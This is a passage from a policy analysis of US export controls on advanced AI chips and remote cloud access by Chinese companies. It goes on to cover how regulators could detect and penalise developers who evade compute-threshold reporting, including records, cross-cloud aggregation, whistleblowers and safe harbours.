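After the 2022 rule, BIS saw Chinese companies using third countries to get restricted chips, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. BIS therefore added an ultimate-parent test in its October 2023 amendments, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the customer, or the company at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo. China is the most important of these for AI. The test applies through any number of intermediate companies, so it covers a Malaysian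 company owned by a Singaporean holding company that belongs to a Chinese group.

BIS then cast doubt on the test by reorganising its rules. In January 2025, the diffusion rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing system. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. BIS didn't answer until 31 May 2026, when it confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters still needed a licence to sell the chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements*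 (2026) added that the requirement covered servers and other products containing the chips.

Records show that the ambiguity existed, but not how far Chinese companies used it. *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report, describes an unsigned paper circulating in Washington that warned of open "floodgates". One chip industry source guessed that subsidiaries had received hundreds of thousands of chips, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought they had "very likely" bought them at scale. Nvidia replied that the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter requiring licences. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports a worry among officials, which is weaker evidence than shipping records would be.

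BIS called its guidance a clarification, and the lawyers in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) mostly agreed. That would mean the licence requirement never lapsed, and anyone who shipped chips to these subsidiaries without a licence broke the law. Crowell & Moring advise companies with possible past violations to consider reporting themselves. BIS was more lenient towards the buyers. It let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice", so closing the gap did not reduce their existing computing power.

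### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips can rent time on them in someone else's data centre abroad, without owning the chips or bringing them into China. National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology policy, estimates that chips rented abroad provided about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. In April it had estimated more than a third, but it has since changed its model, so the two figures don't show that renting declined. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, it puts the rented share at about a third, or the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. It calls these numbers illustrative, which seems right because they depend on guesses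 about who is renting the chips.

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks known overseas sites with links to Chinese tenants, and about 94% of their computing power is at three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor. This concentration should make a rule on renting easier to enforce than one on smuggled chips.

A disclosure from the House of Representatives on 19 November revealed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for permission to use 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS had returned the applications without action. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, but the allegations are unproven. Oracle reportedly cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after American officials raised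 concerns, although such a lease was not clearly illegal when the companies agreed to it.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS addressed renting in an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also formally rescinds the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The technical limits for chips stay the same, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but how a chip is used after delivery now matters.

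A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies that meet the ultimate-parent test access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' total processing performance, the score used in the earlier rules. An H100 scores 15,832, and National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s exceed the limit. The diffusion rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

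This limit is low compared with the thresholds in AI safety laws. At 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A company would need about a year to train a model with 10^25 FLOP on them, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit therefore covers many clusters that are too small for frontier training but large enough to run models for many users.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) defines as separate sites whose physical or digital connections let them work as a single pool. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the supplier needs a licence. Unlinked sites apparently count separately, so the company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. That would be a poor way to train one large model,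 because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training, but it would work well for answering users' requests.

Chip suppliers usually don't know who rents time in their customers' data centres. BIS expects them to get details of each data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping. This presumption is sensible because the data centre has the information and the supplier can refuse to sell without it.

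The licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The customer checks seem to go further, because they cover ownership or control of any kind. Holland & Knight read this as an expansive view of what a parent is. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. But a data centre that learns that a Chinese investor holds 30% of a Singaporean customer has to guess whether that stake amounts to ownership or control under the rule. A stated ownership percentage or a definition of control would resolve this.

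The limit also covers computing power provided "for" a Chinese company. If a Japanese company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese one, the supplier needs a licence when it has reason to know this. The rule also applies to later changes of use. A data centre that received its chips lawfully and starts renting them to Chinese companies a year later needs authorisation because BIS treats the change as a new transfer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A lookback period is therefore unnecessary, since the data centre gains nothing by waiting.

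The rule makes an exception for systems that only rank, filter or suggest content or products, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, so the exception matters a great deal there. The system must be "exclusively" for such uses and can't generate content, so the same chips couldn't also be used to train a language model, even at different times. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, but it would be hard to tell from outside the data centre if other work were being labelled as recommendation.

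BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because it thinks the risk of diversion there is high. Shipments to customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports them every month.

### Existing providers and American data centres

Data centres that already provide a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The alternative, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), is facing "future export restrictions". That threat could work well even against a foreign company that BIS would struggle to fine, because a data centre that can't buy new chips falls behind within a couple of years.

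The drafting is weak, though. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS neither defines "significant" nor identifies which prohibition the licence would lift. The obvious reading of "significant" is the 12 million TPP limit, but a provider with 9 million can't be sure that reading is right. BIS will judge applications case by case but, as ChinaTalk notes, hasn't said what factors it will consider. BIS expects only about a hundred more applications a year.

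The rule restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't reach data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company could therefore replace 10,000 rented chips in Johor with 10,000 in Virginia, unless another law stopped it. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. Amending the same section may not be enough, because its wording depends on chips leaving the country. Congress has considered but not passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would expand BIS's authority over cloud access.

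The rule leaves out American data centres. This does less harm than it might, because the government can inspect them and order them to cut off a customer, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check.

How much the rule slows China depends on how much rented computing power it blocks. ChinaTalk used a model to estimate that blocking each additional 10% of China's rented computing power would delay its supply of frontier computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, blocking half would delay it by five or six months. The estimate covers only computing power, and Chinese developers could make up part of the shortfall with distillation or better algorithms.

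### Whether renting was already illegal

When BIS issued the remote-access rule, it also argued that its October 2023 rule already covered some rentals. The 2023 rule requires a licence for chips "for an entity" that meets the ultimate-parent test. In the remote-access rule's preamble, which Holland & Knight quote, BIS wrote that this control "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments with such a company as the recipient or end user. BIS says it also applies if the company bought the chips indirectly or was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. BIS told companies in violation to report themselves.

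On this reading, the older control and the new limit can give opposite results. The table covers the case where a single Chinese company rents the chips and had no part in buying them.

| Data centre | H100s rented | 2023 control, as BIS now reads it | November 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 10,000 H100s | 3,000 | Not covered, 30% of the total | Covered, 47.5 million TPP |
| Japan, 1,000 H100s | 600 | Covered, 60% of the total | Not covered, 9.5 million TPP |
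| Two linked sites in Japan, 2,000 H100s each | 500 at each | Not covered, 25% of the total | Covered, 15.8 million TPP |
| Virginia, 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | Not covered, no export | Not covered, no export |

A data centre can get below 50% by adding other customers, but that wouldn't help it get below an absolute limit. The 50% test makes more sense as a way to identify data centres built for a Chinese tenant, and BIS can reasonably argue that chips for such a building are "for" the tenant.

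BIS, however, had advised companies in 2009 that providing computing power as a service was outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale adds that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. In May 2025, BIS warned that foreign companies could be put on the Entity List for training models for Chinese parties if those models had weapons uses, "even where no export violation occurs", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A company could fairly conclude that training a model for a Chinese customer was not in itself a violation.

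BIS can answer some of this. The 2009 advice concerned the company selling the service, while the 2023 control applies to whoever supplies the chips. BIS guidance also warned chip exporters to look out for cloud customers that couldn't affirm that their users were not headquartered in China, so exporters who read it knew that BIS cared about remote users. But a warning sign is only a reason to ask questions, and exporters couldn't learn from it that a tenant with 51% of a data centre makes the sale illegal while one with 49% doesn't.

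Lawyers had not agreed on BIS's reading either. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concludes that the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access, and National Law Review treats BIS's position as retroactive. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to an agency's new interpretation that would have exposed a company to large liabilities for conduct the agency had long left alone. A cloud provider or chip supplier could make a similar argument against BIS's reading.

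The objection that companies lacked notice is persuasive for ordinary rentals before November 2026, but much weaker for chips that a Chinese company secretly bought through someone else. BIS would have done better to apply the 50% test only from the rule's effective date. A supplier that reports an old rental may be admitting to a violation for something that was legal at the time, which discourages reporting.

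### Using American models without the weights

A foreign company can use a model over the internet without having its weights or the chips to run it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department tried to control this kind of access by sending the company a letter that required an export licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. National Law Review reports that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners". Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions.

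The government never published the letters, so their legal basis is uncertain. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, McGuire explained that export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. He couldn't tell without seeing the letter how the department had extended this rule to requests sent over the internet. Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of every user in the United States, and some of its own staff were presumably barred from the model they worked on. Anthropic took the model offline. Reports that a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and a call from Amazon's chief executive prompted the order are unconfirmed.

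The order applied to foreigners everywhere, so a Chinese company couldn't avoid it by using a subsidiary in Singapore. For the same reason, it also cut off Canadian hospitals and French banks, and the department started making exceptions after two weeks.

Without such an order, a Chinese company can use US AI services through a subsidiary abroad. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but that list mainly restricts military purchasing. Export law in July 2026 didn't bar the subsidiaries from using the services. Google said it allows services in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that ban distillation. OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce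 its protections.

Anthropic also alleged to a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, in nearly 29 million exchanges. If the figures are right, each account averaged about 1,160 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. A limit on each account would have caught little, so the useful measure was the total across accounts with the same owner.

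The remote-access rule might cover some of these services by accident. According to Holland & Knight, it extends to a data centre whose customer provides models to a Chinese company. If an American developer rents chips in Japan and uses them to serve Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, the supplier of those chips may need a licence. BIS hasn't explained how to count computing power when thousands of customers share the same chips. The developer could also avoid the question by serving that customer from the United States.

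### How long each gap stayed open

| Gap | What the repair measured | How long the gap lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower connections (A800, H800) | Size: processing score and density | 13 months, October 2022 to November 2023 |
| Chips below the grey zone (H20) | None of these, a letter about one product | Nearly 17 months, then open again from July 2025 |
| Unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies | Ownership: 50% | Closed for six weeks in 2025, otherwise open |
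| Doubt about sales to overseas subsidiaries | Ownership: ultimate parent | Just over a year, May 2025 to May 2026 |
| Rented chips abroad | Use and size, with an ownership test | About four years, or less on BIS's reading |
| Rented chips in the United States | No repair yet | Still open |

The size limits were the easiest rules to apply but also the easiest to design around, because Nvidia could calculate a new chip's score before making it. The ultimate-parent test has lasted better, as its wording has needed little change since 2023. The doubts about it came from BIS's own reorganisation. A drafter who replaces one regime with another should therefore state on the day of the change which older rules survive.

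Controls on use took the longest to introduce, partly because they depend on what data centre operators know about their customers. None of the fixes to the rules used a lookback period, although BIS's interpretation of the 2023 rule has a similar effect for anyone who supplied a rented data centre over the past three years.

Even in a year, companies can build up a stock of chips that they keep after the rule is fixed. The A800s and H800s that Nvidia had delivered stayed in China after October 2023, and the May 2026 guidance let data centres keep the chips they had. The remote-access rule, with its 90-day deadline, is the first of these fixes to put existing use at risk, and BIS must decide by February how many of those licences to grant.

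## Finding and penalising evasion

An aggregation rule works only if someone can see all the computing work it is meant to add together. Suppose three companies with the same owner each rent chips from a different cloud provider, and each puts 4 × 10^25 operations into the same model. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, is over the American threshold, but each provider sees only a customer well below it. To apply the rule, a regulator has to find out that the three customers have the same owner and worked on the same model.

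### The records a regulator needs

| Question | Records that answer it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute went into the model? | Training logs, saved versions of the weights, cloud invoices | The developer and its cloud providers |
| Which companies count together? | Past and present owners with dates and percentages, exclusive contracts | The developer |
| What has the developer moved elsewhere? | Notices of sales, licences and copies of weights | The developer and the recipient |
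| How large is the developer? | Accounts, and reports from large customers | The developer and its customers |

A law should require companies to keep these records for longer than the lookback period. American law generally gives the government five years to seek a civil penalty. If a threshold covers the previous 36 months, a regulator that acts at the end of those five years needs figures up to eight years old. A developer required to keep records for only 36 months could lawfully have deleted all of them.

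The law could also make it harder to rewrite old logs by requiring developers to file a cryptographic hash of them every month. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The regulator would hold only the codes, so it would learn nothing about how the developer trains its models until it had reason to ask for the logs. A hash can't prove that the original log was true, but faking records every month is harder than faking them after an investigator has explained the problem.

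The FRONTIER Act is a useful starting point for tracing ownership. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. A privately held developer has to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. An official could compare those names with the owners of a supposedly independent reseller. However, the developer doesn't have to give the dates or sizes of past holdings, or list the companies it controls.

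If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer only has to name owners of 50% or more. This leaves a smaller gap than it seems to, because American securities law already makes people disclose holdings above 5% in listed companies. The gap is larger for a developer whose parent is listed only on a foreign exchange.

The developer must renew its statement every year, or by the date a frontier model changes owner if that comes first. But the bill doesn't require the statement to name the model or the buyer. Read literally, the bill would let a developer sell its most capable model and renew by submitting the same list of shareholders. The official who designs the form could fix this by asking for the recipient, its owners, the price, and whether the seller kept a copy. Like New York's disclosure rule, the bill also doesn't cover licences and extra copies, which should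 require notice too.

Customers' reports can provide a check on the revenue a developer declares. S. 4825, the U.S. Senate bill that would tax AI companies in shares, requires any business that spends more than a set amount on AI products in a year (currently a little over $30 million) to report its purchases and name the sellers. These reports would probably expose a developer that hid $300 million of sales to large banks, but a developer that sold $20 subscriptions to the public would appear in almost none of them.

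### Checking a declared total

In the Joint Research Centre study, Heim and three co-authors distinguish between developers who understate the compute they used for a declared run and developers who fail to declare a run at all.

The easiest check on a declared run is to compare the developer's formula and hardware estimates with each other and with a third estimate based on electricity use. Suppose the developer reports using 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip, with its share of the building's equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The run should have used about 30 gigawatt-hours. If the data centre used 60 over the same period, the developer has to explain the other half, which may have gone to serving customers.

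Heim and co-authors would treat a gap of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so comparing them can't settle a dispute about a model close to the threshold. It also can't reliably detect fraud, because the developer supplies most of the inputs. I would start asking questions before the gap reached tenfold, since a fivefold gap is already well outside the normal range.

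Cloud providers can supply evidence that doesn't come from the developer. They know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the compute the customer could have used for training. This check is weaker when the developer and the provider belong to the same company. It is also harder to apply in Europe, because about 75% of data centres are elsewhere and the European Commission's power to demand cloud data is unclear. The Joint Research Centre study therefore suggests that developers voluntarily ask their providers for usage data to prove that they have complied.

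Earlier notification can also help a regulator detect evasion. The AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will exceed the threshold. The study recommends notification when the developer commits its chips to a training run, with details of the cluster, the expected efficiency, and the shortest and longest planned duration. A regulator could then compare the plan with the result. If a developer planned for between 1.1 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations and then reported 9.9 × 10^25, the regulator could request the logs for that run first.

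### Finding runs that nobody declared

A regulator can look for undeclared runs by finding out who has enough chips for one. Biden's executive order required companies to report any cluster with a top speed above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That limit was too high, because 40,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed reach 10^26 operations in about 73 days. Heim and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the order would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

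Regulators can also use chip sales to map computing clusters. If Nvidia reported selling 50,000 chips to a group that had registered clusters containing 30,000, an official could ask where the other 20,000 were. Satellite images and other intelligence can reveal large data centres, but the Joint Research Centre study proposes reserving intrusive monitoring for high-risk companies that regulators suspect of persistent fraud.

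A model's performance can also point to an under-reported training run. If a developer reports 2 × 10^25 operations for a model that performs like others trained with ten times as much compute, it may have found a better algorithm, distilled a larger model or lied about the total. The mismatch can justify an inspection but not a fine. If the developer says it built on another model, the regulator can test whether its model derives from that one.

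Whistleblowers may be the best source of evidence, because a large training run involves engineers, finance staff and data centre operators. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident in confidence, but a false compute total doesn't count as one. The bill also has no protection against retaliation.

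Congress could also reward whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with more than $1 million in sanctions. AI researchers can risk losing shares worth millions of dollars by reporting evasion, so a similar reward would work only if the penalties were large.

### Training across several clouds or sites

Using several sites isn't suspicious in itself. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI and Google have already trained leading models across more than one data centre, and that limits on electricity supply will encourage others to do the same. A regulator therefore can't treat every multi-site run as structuring, and needs the developer to report all the sites as one run.

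Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could feasibly train models above the existing thresholds on hardware spread across many sites. If that is right, inspecting only the largest data centres isn't enough to detect evasion.

The main defence against evasion on rented chips is to combine information from different cloud providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that each provider identify its customers and report large jobs to a central body. The reporting limit has to be far below the legal threshold, because the body is looking for parts of a run. They suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for a threshold of 10^26. Each of the three companies in the opening example used 40 times the reporting limit, so all three would appear in the reports.

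The central body would also look at how fast a customer uses compute. Heim and colleagues explain that a provider that has seen only part of a run can still notice that the customer has enough chips to finish a frontier model. A customer with 40,000 H100s would attract attention in the first week, long before its total compute reached any threshold.

Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms. A job that might be training gets inspected, even if it turns out to be a weather simulation. They aim to slow hidden training rather than make it impossible, and count the system as a success if it stretches a run from months to three years or more, by which time other developers would have moved on. As with lookback periods, delay is a reasonable aim for commercial models but not for dangerous capabilities.

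The argument is promising, but Seferis and Fist didn't test the method on real cloud records. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that all of them take part. The method would also miss a developer with its own data centres unless the law treated that developer as its own cloud provider. Seferis and Fist identify one case in which the method would fail. Whether that case arises depends on future advances in training, so regulators would have to keep revising the method.

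Seferis and Fist would protect privacy by giving the central body customer codes instead of names. If each company had its own code, the three sister companies would look unrelated. Each corporate group should therefore have a single code, so providers need to know who ultimately owns their customers. Similar checks are already expected at overseas data centres under the November 2026 export rule. For safety laws, Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was too slow, and that detecting evasion would be difficult unless providers shared information.

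A chip registry, in which owners report when they buy, sell or scrap advanced chips, would cover hardware that nobody rents. Rahman considers a registry especially useful against distributed training, which needs more chips because it is less efficient than training in one place. Future chips could also confirm roughly where they are by answering a signal from a server in a known location, since the delay in the reply limits how far from the server they can be. But manufacturers would have to build this in, and replacing the chips already in use would take years. Rahman recommends combining a registry with inspections, whistleblower programmes and registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

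Kryś and colleagues describe projects in which volunteers contribute chips to a training run over the internet. Some of these projects aim to remove central control altogether. An aggregation rule can add up the volunteers' compute, but the law also needs to say who must report it. It could place that duty on whoever organises the run or, if nobody does, on whoever publishes the finished model.

### Penalties and the gain from evasion

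A large developer that operates without a current disclosure statement under the FRONTIER Act would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A developer with annual spending of $5 billion spends that amount in less than seven hours. Most other violations of the bill's reporting rules carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. This larger penalty applies to any violation of "this section", which includes the registration duty, so the government could seek it for a missing disclosure statement too. A court might well decide that the specific $10,000 penalty applies instead, and Congress should settle the question before it passes the bill.

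A penalty has to be judged against the chance of getting caught. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by that chance. Suppose a developer conceals its status for two years:

| Penalty | Total for two years | Expected penalty, 10% chance of detection | Expected penalty, 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a day | $7.3 million | $0.73 million | $3.65 million |
| Up to $1 million a day | $730 million | $73 million | $365 million |

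If concealment saves the developer $20 million in audits and reports, the larger penalty deters it at both the 10% and 50% detection rates, while the smaller penalty deters it at neither. If concealment also lets the developer release a model three months early, at $50 million a month in profit, the developer gains another $150 million, and the larger penalty is enough only at the 50% rate. To deter the $150 million gain alone, the penalty must exceed $300 million at a 50% chance of detection and $1.5 billion at 10%.

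The table uses maximum penalties, and courts may impose smaller ones. It also leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the embarrassment of a public case, which could matter more to a well-known developer than the fine. The chance of getting caught also grows the longer concealment lasts. If it is 10% each year, it reaches about 41% over five years.

A penalty tied to the developer's size or its gain from evasion would deter evasion better than a fixed daily amount. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American law could take away the estimated gain and add a fine that is a multiple of it, with a lower multiple for developers that report themselves.

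Penalties also have to reach a company that can pay them. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalties apply to the developer, which might be a subsidiary with few assets. The bill guards against evasion much better in its emergency orders, which the Commerce Secretary could issue to stop an imminent catastrophic risk. These orders bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps them do what the order forbids. They also normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to ten years. Congress could extend the rules on affiliates and successors to ordinary penalties once it corrects the bill's definition of an affiliate.

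Under S. 4825, a company that underpays would have to give the government 60% of its shares instead of 50%. The existing owners of a company worth $100 billion would keep $50 billion if it pays, $40 billion if it is caught underpaying, and all $100 billion if it escapes the tax entirely. By evading, they would keep an average of $94 billion at a 10% chance of detection and $70 billion at 50%, so evasion is profitable on average unless the chance of detection is above 83%. The bill also adds $1 million for failing to file a return, which makes no difference at this scale. A famous developer could hardly hide its sales, so the weak penalty matters most for companies that could plausibly claim that their AI receipts are below $200 million.

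The bill's wording may also produce the wrong percentage. The penalty is the difference between the 60% amount and what the company has already paid, and it is added to the original tax. A company with 100 shares would owe 100 new shares at the 50% rate and 150 at the 60% rate. If it has paid nothing, a literal reading adds a penalty of 150 shares to the 100 owed in tax, which would give the government 250 of 350 shares, or 71%. Subtracting the tax due instead of the tax paid would give 60%. The penalty also applies to "any underpayment", even one share, although the tax code's general defence for reasonable mistakes might help an honest company.

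### Confidentiality, competition and small developers

Compute records show how many chips a developer is using and when it started using them. A rival could use this to estimate the cost of the developer's next model and guess its release date. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers while also building their own models or holding stakes in developers. If they had to share reports with each other, the rule against structuring could make it easier for them to coordinate or to undercut smaller rivals. Reports should therefore go only to the regulator, which would tell a provider no more than it needed to answer a question.

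As Heim and colleagues point out, regulators can usually estimate compute from billing records without seeing a customer's code or training data. The FRONTIER Act lets developers remove trade secrets from published reports, but the Commerce Department official still receives the full version. The Act also exempts the outside assessments of very large developers from public-records requests. A compute-reporting law should give raw usage data the same exemption.

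Universities and small firms have little to hide and few staff to handle paperwork. Rahman discusses a proposed treaty that would register every cluster with at least the computing power of 16 H100s. At Rahman's price of $25,000 a chip, that is $400,000 of hardware, so the rule would cover many university departments. Biden's threshold of about 100,000 chips was too high, but a threshold of 10,000 would exclude nearly all universities and still cover any single cluster that could reach 10^26 operations in less than nine months.

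A safe harbour, a rule that treats anyone who meets stated conditions as compliant, would reduce the paperwork further. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had used less than a tenth of the threshold on a model might only have to keep its invoices. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, that would cover runs costing up to about $10 million. In a joint project, the limit should apply to the participants' combined compute. If 15 universities each contributed 8 × 10^24 operations to one model, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, and one of them would have to file for the group.

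Larger developers could have a safe harbour based on the voluntary cloud data in the Joint Research Centre study. If a developer filed certificates from all the cloud providers that it and its affiliates used, the regulator would accept the developer's reported compute total unless it had specific evidence of other compute. A developer that owned its data centres would need a certificate from an outside auditor instead. Developers can exploit safe harbours to avoid rules, so a safe harbour should excuse them from routine paperwork but never from the threshold.

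Advance rulings would suit unusual training plans as well as transfers. A developer might want to train one model at two sites that belong to different subsidiaries, because neither site has enough electricity. It could ask whether the two halves count as one run and which company should report it. If the regulator had to answer within 30 days, the developer could settle this before committing its chips. The American tax authority charges a fee for such rulings and publishes them without names. There are so few frontier developers that removing the name might not hide who asked, so an AI regulator should wait until the model is public before publishing the ruling.

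The rules should also include a safe harbour for honest mistakes. The FRONTIER Act excuses false statements in transparency reports if the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Under a similar rule for compute, a developer that reported 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later found that the true total was 1.03 × 10^26 could correct the figure within 30 days of finding the error. It would then take on a frontier developer's duties but pay no fine.
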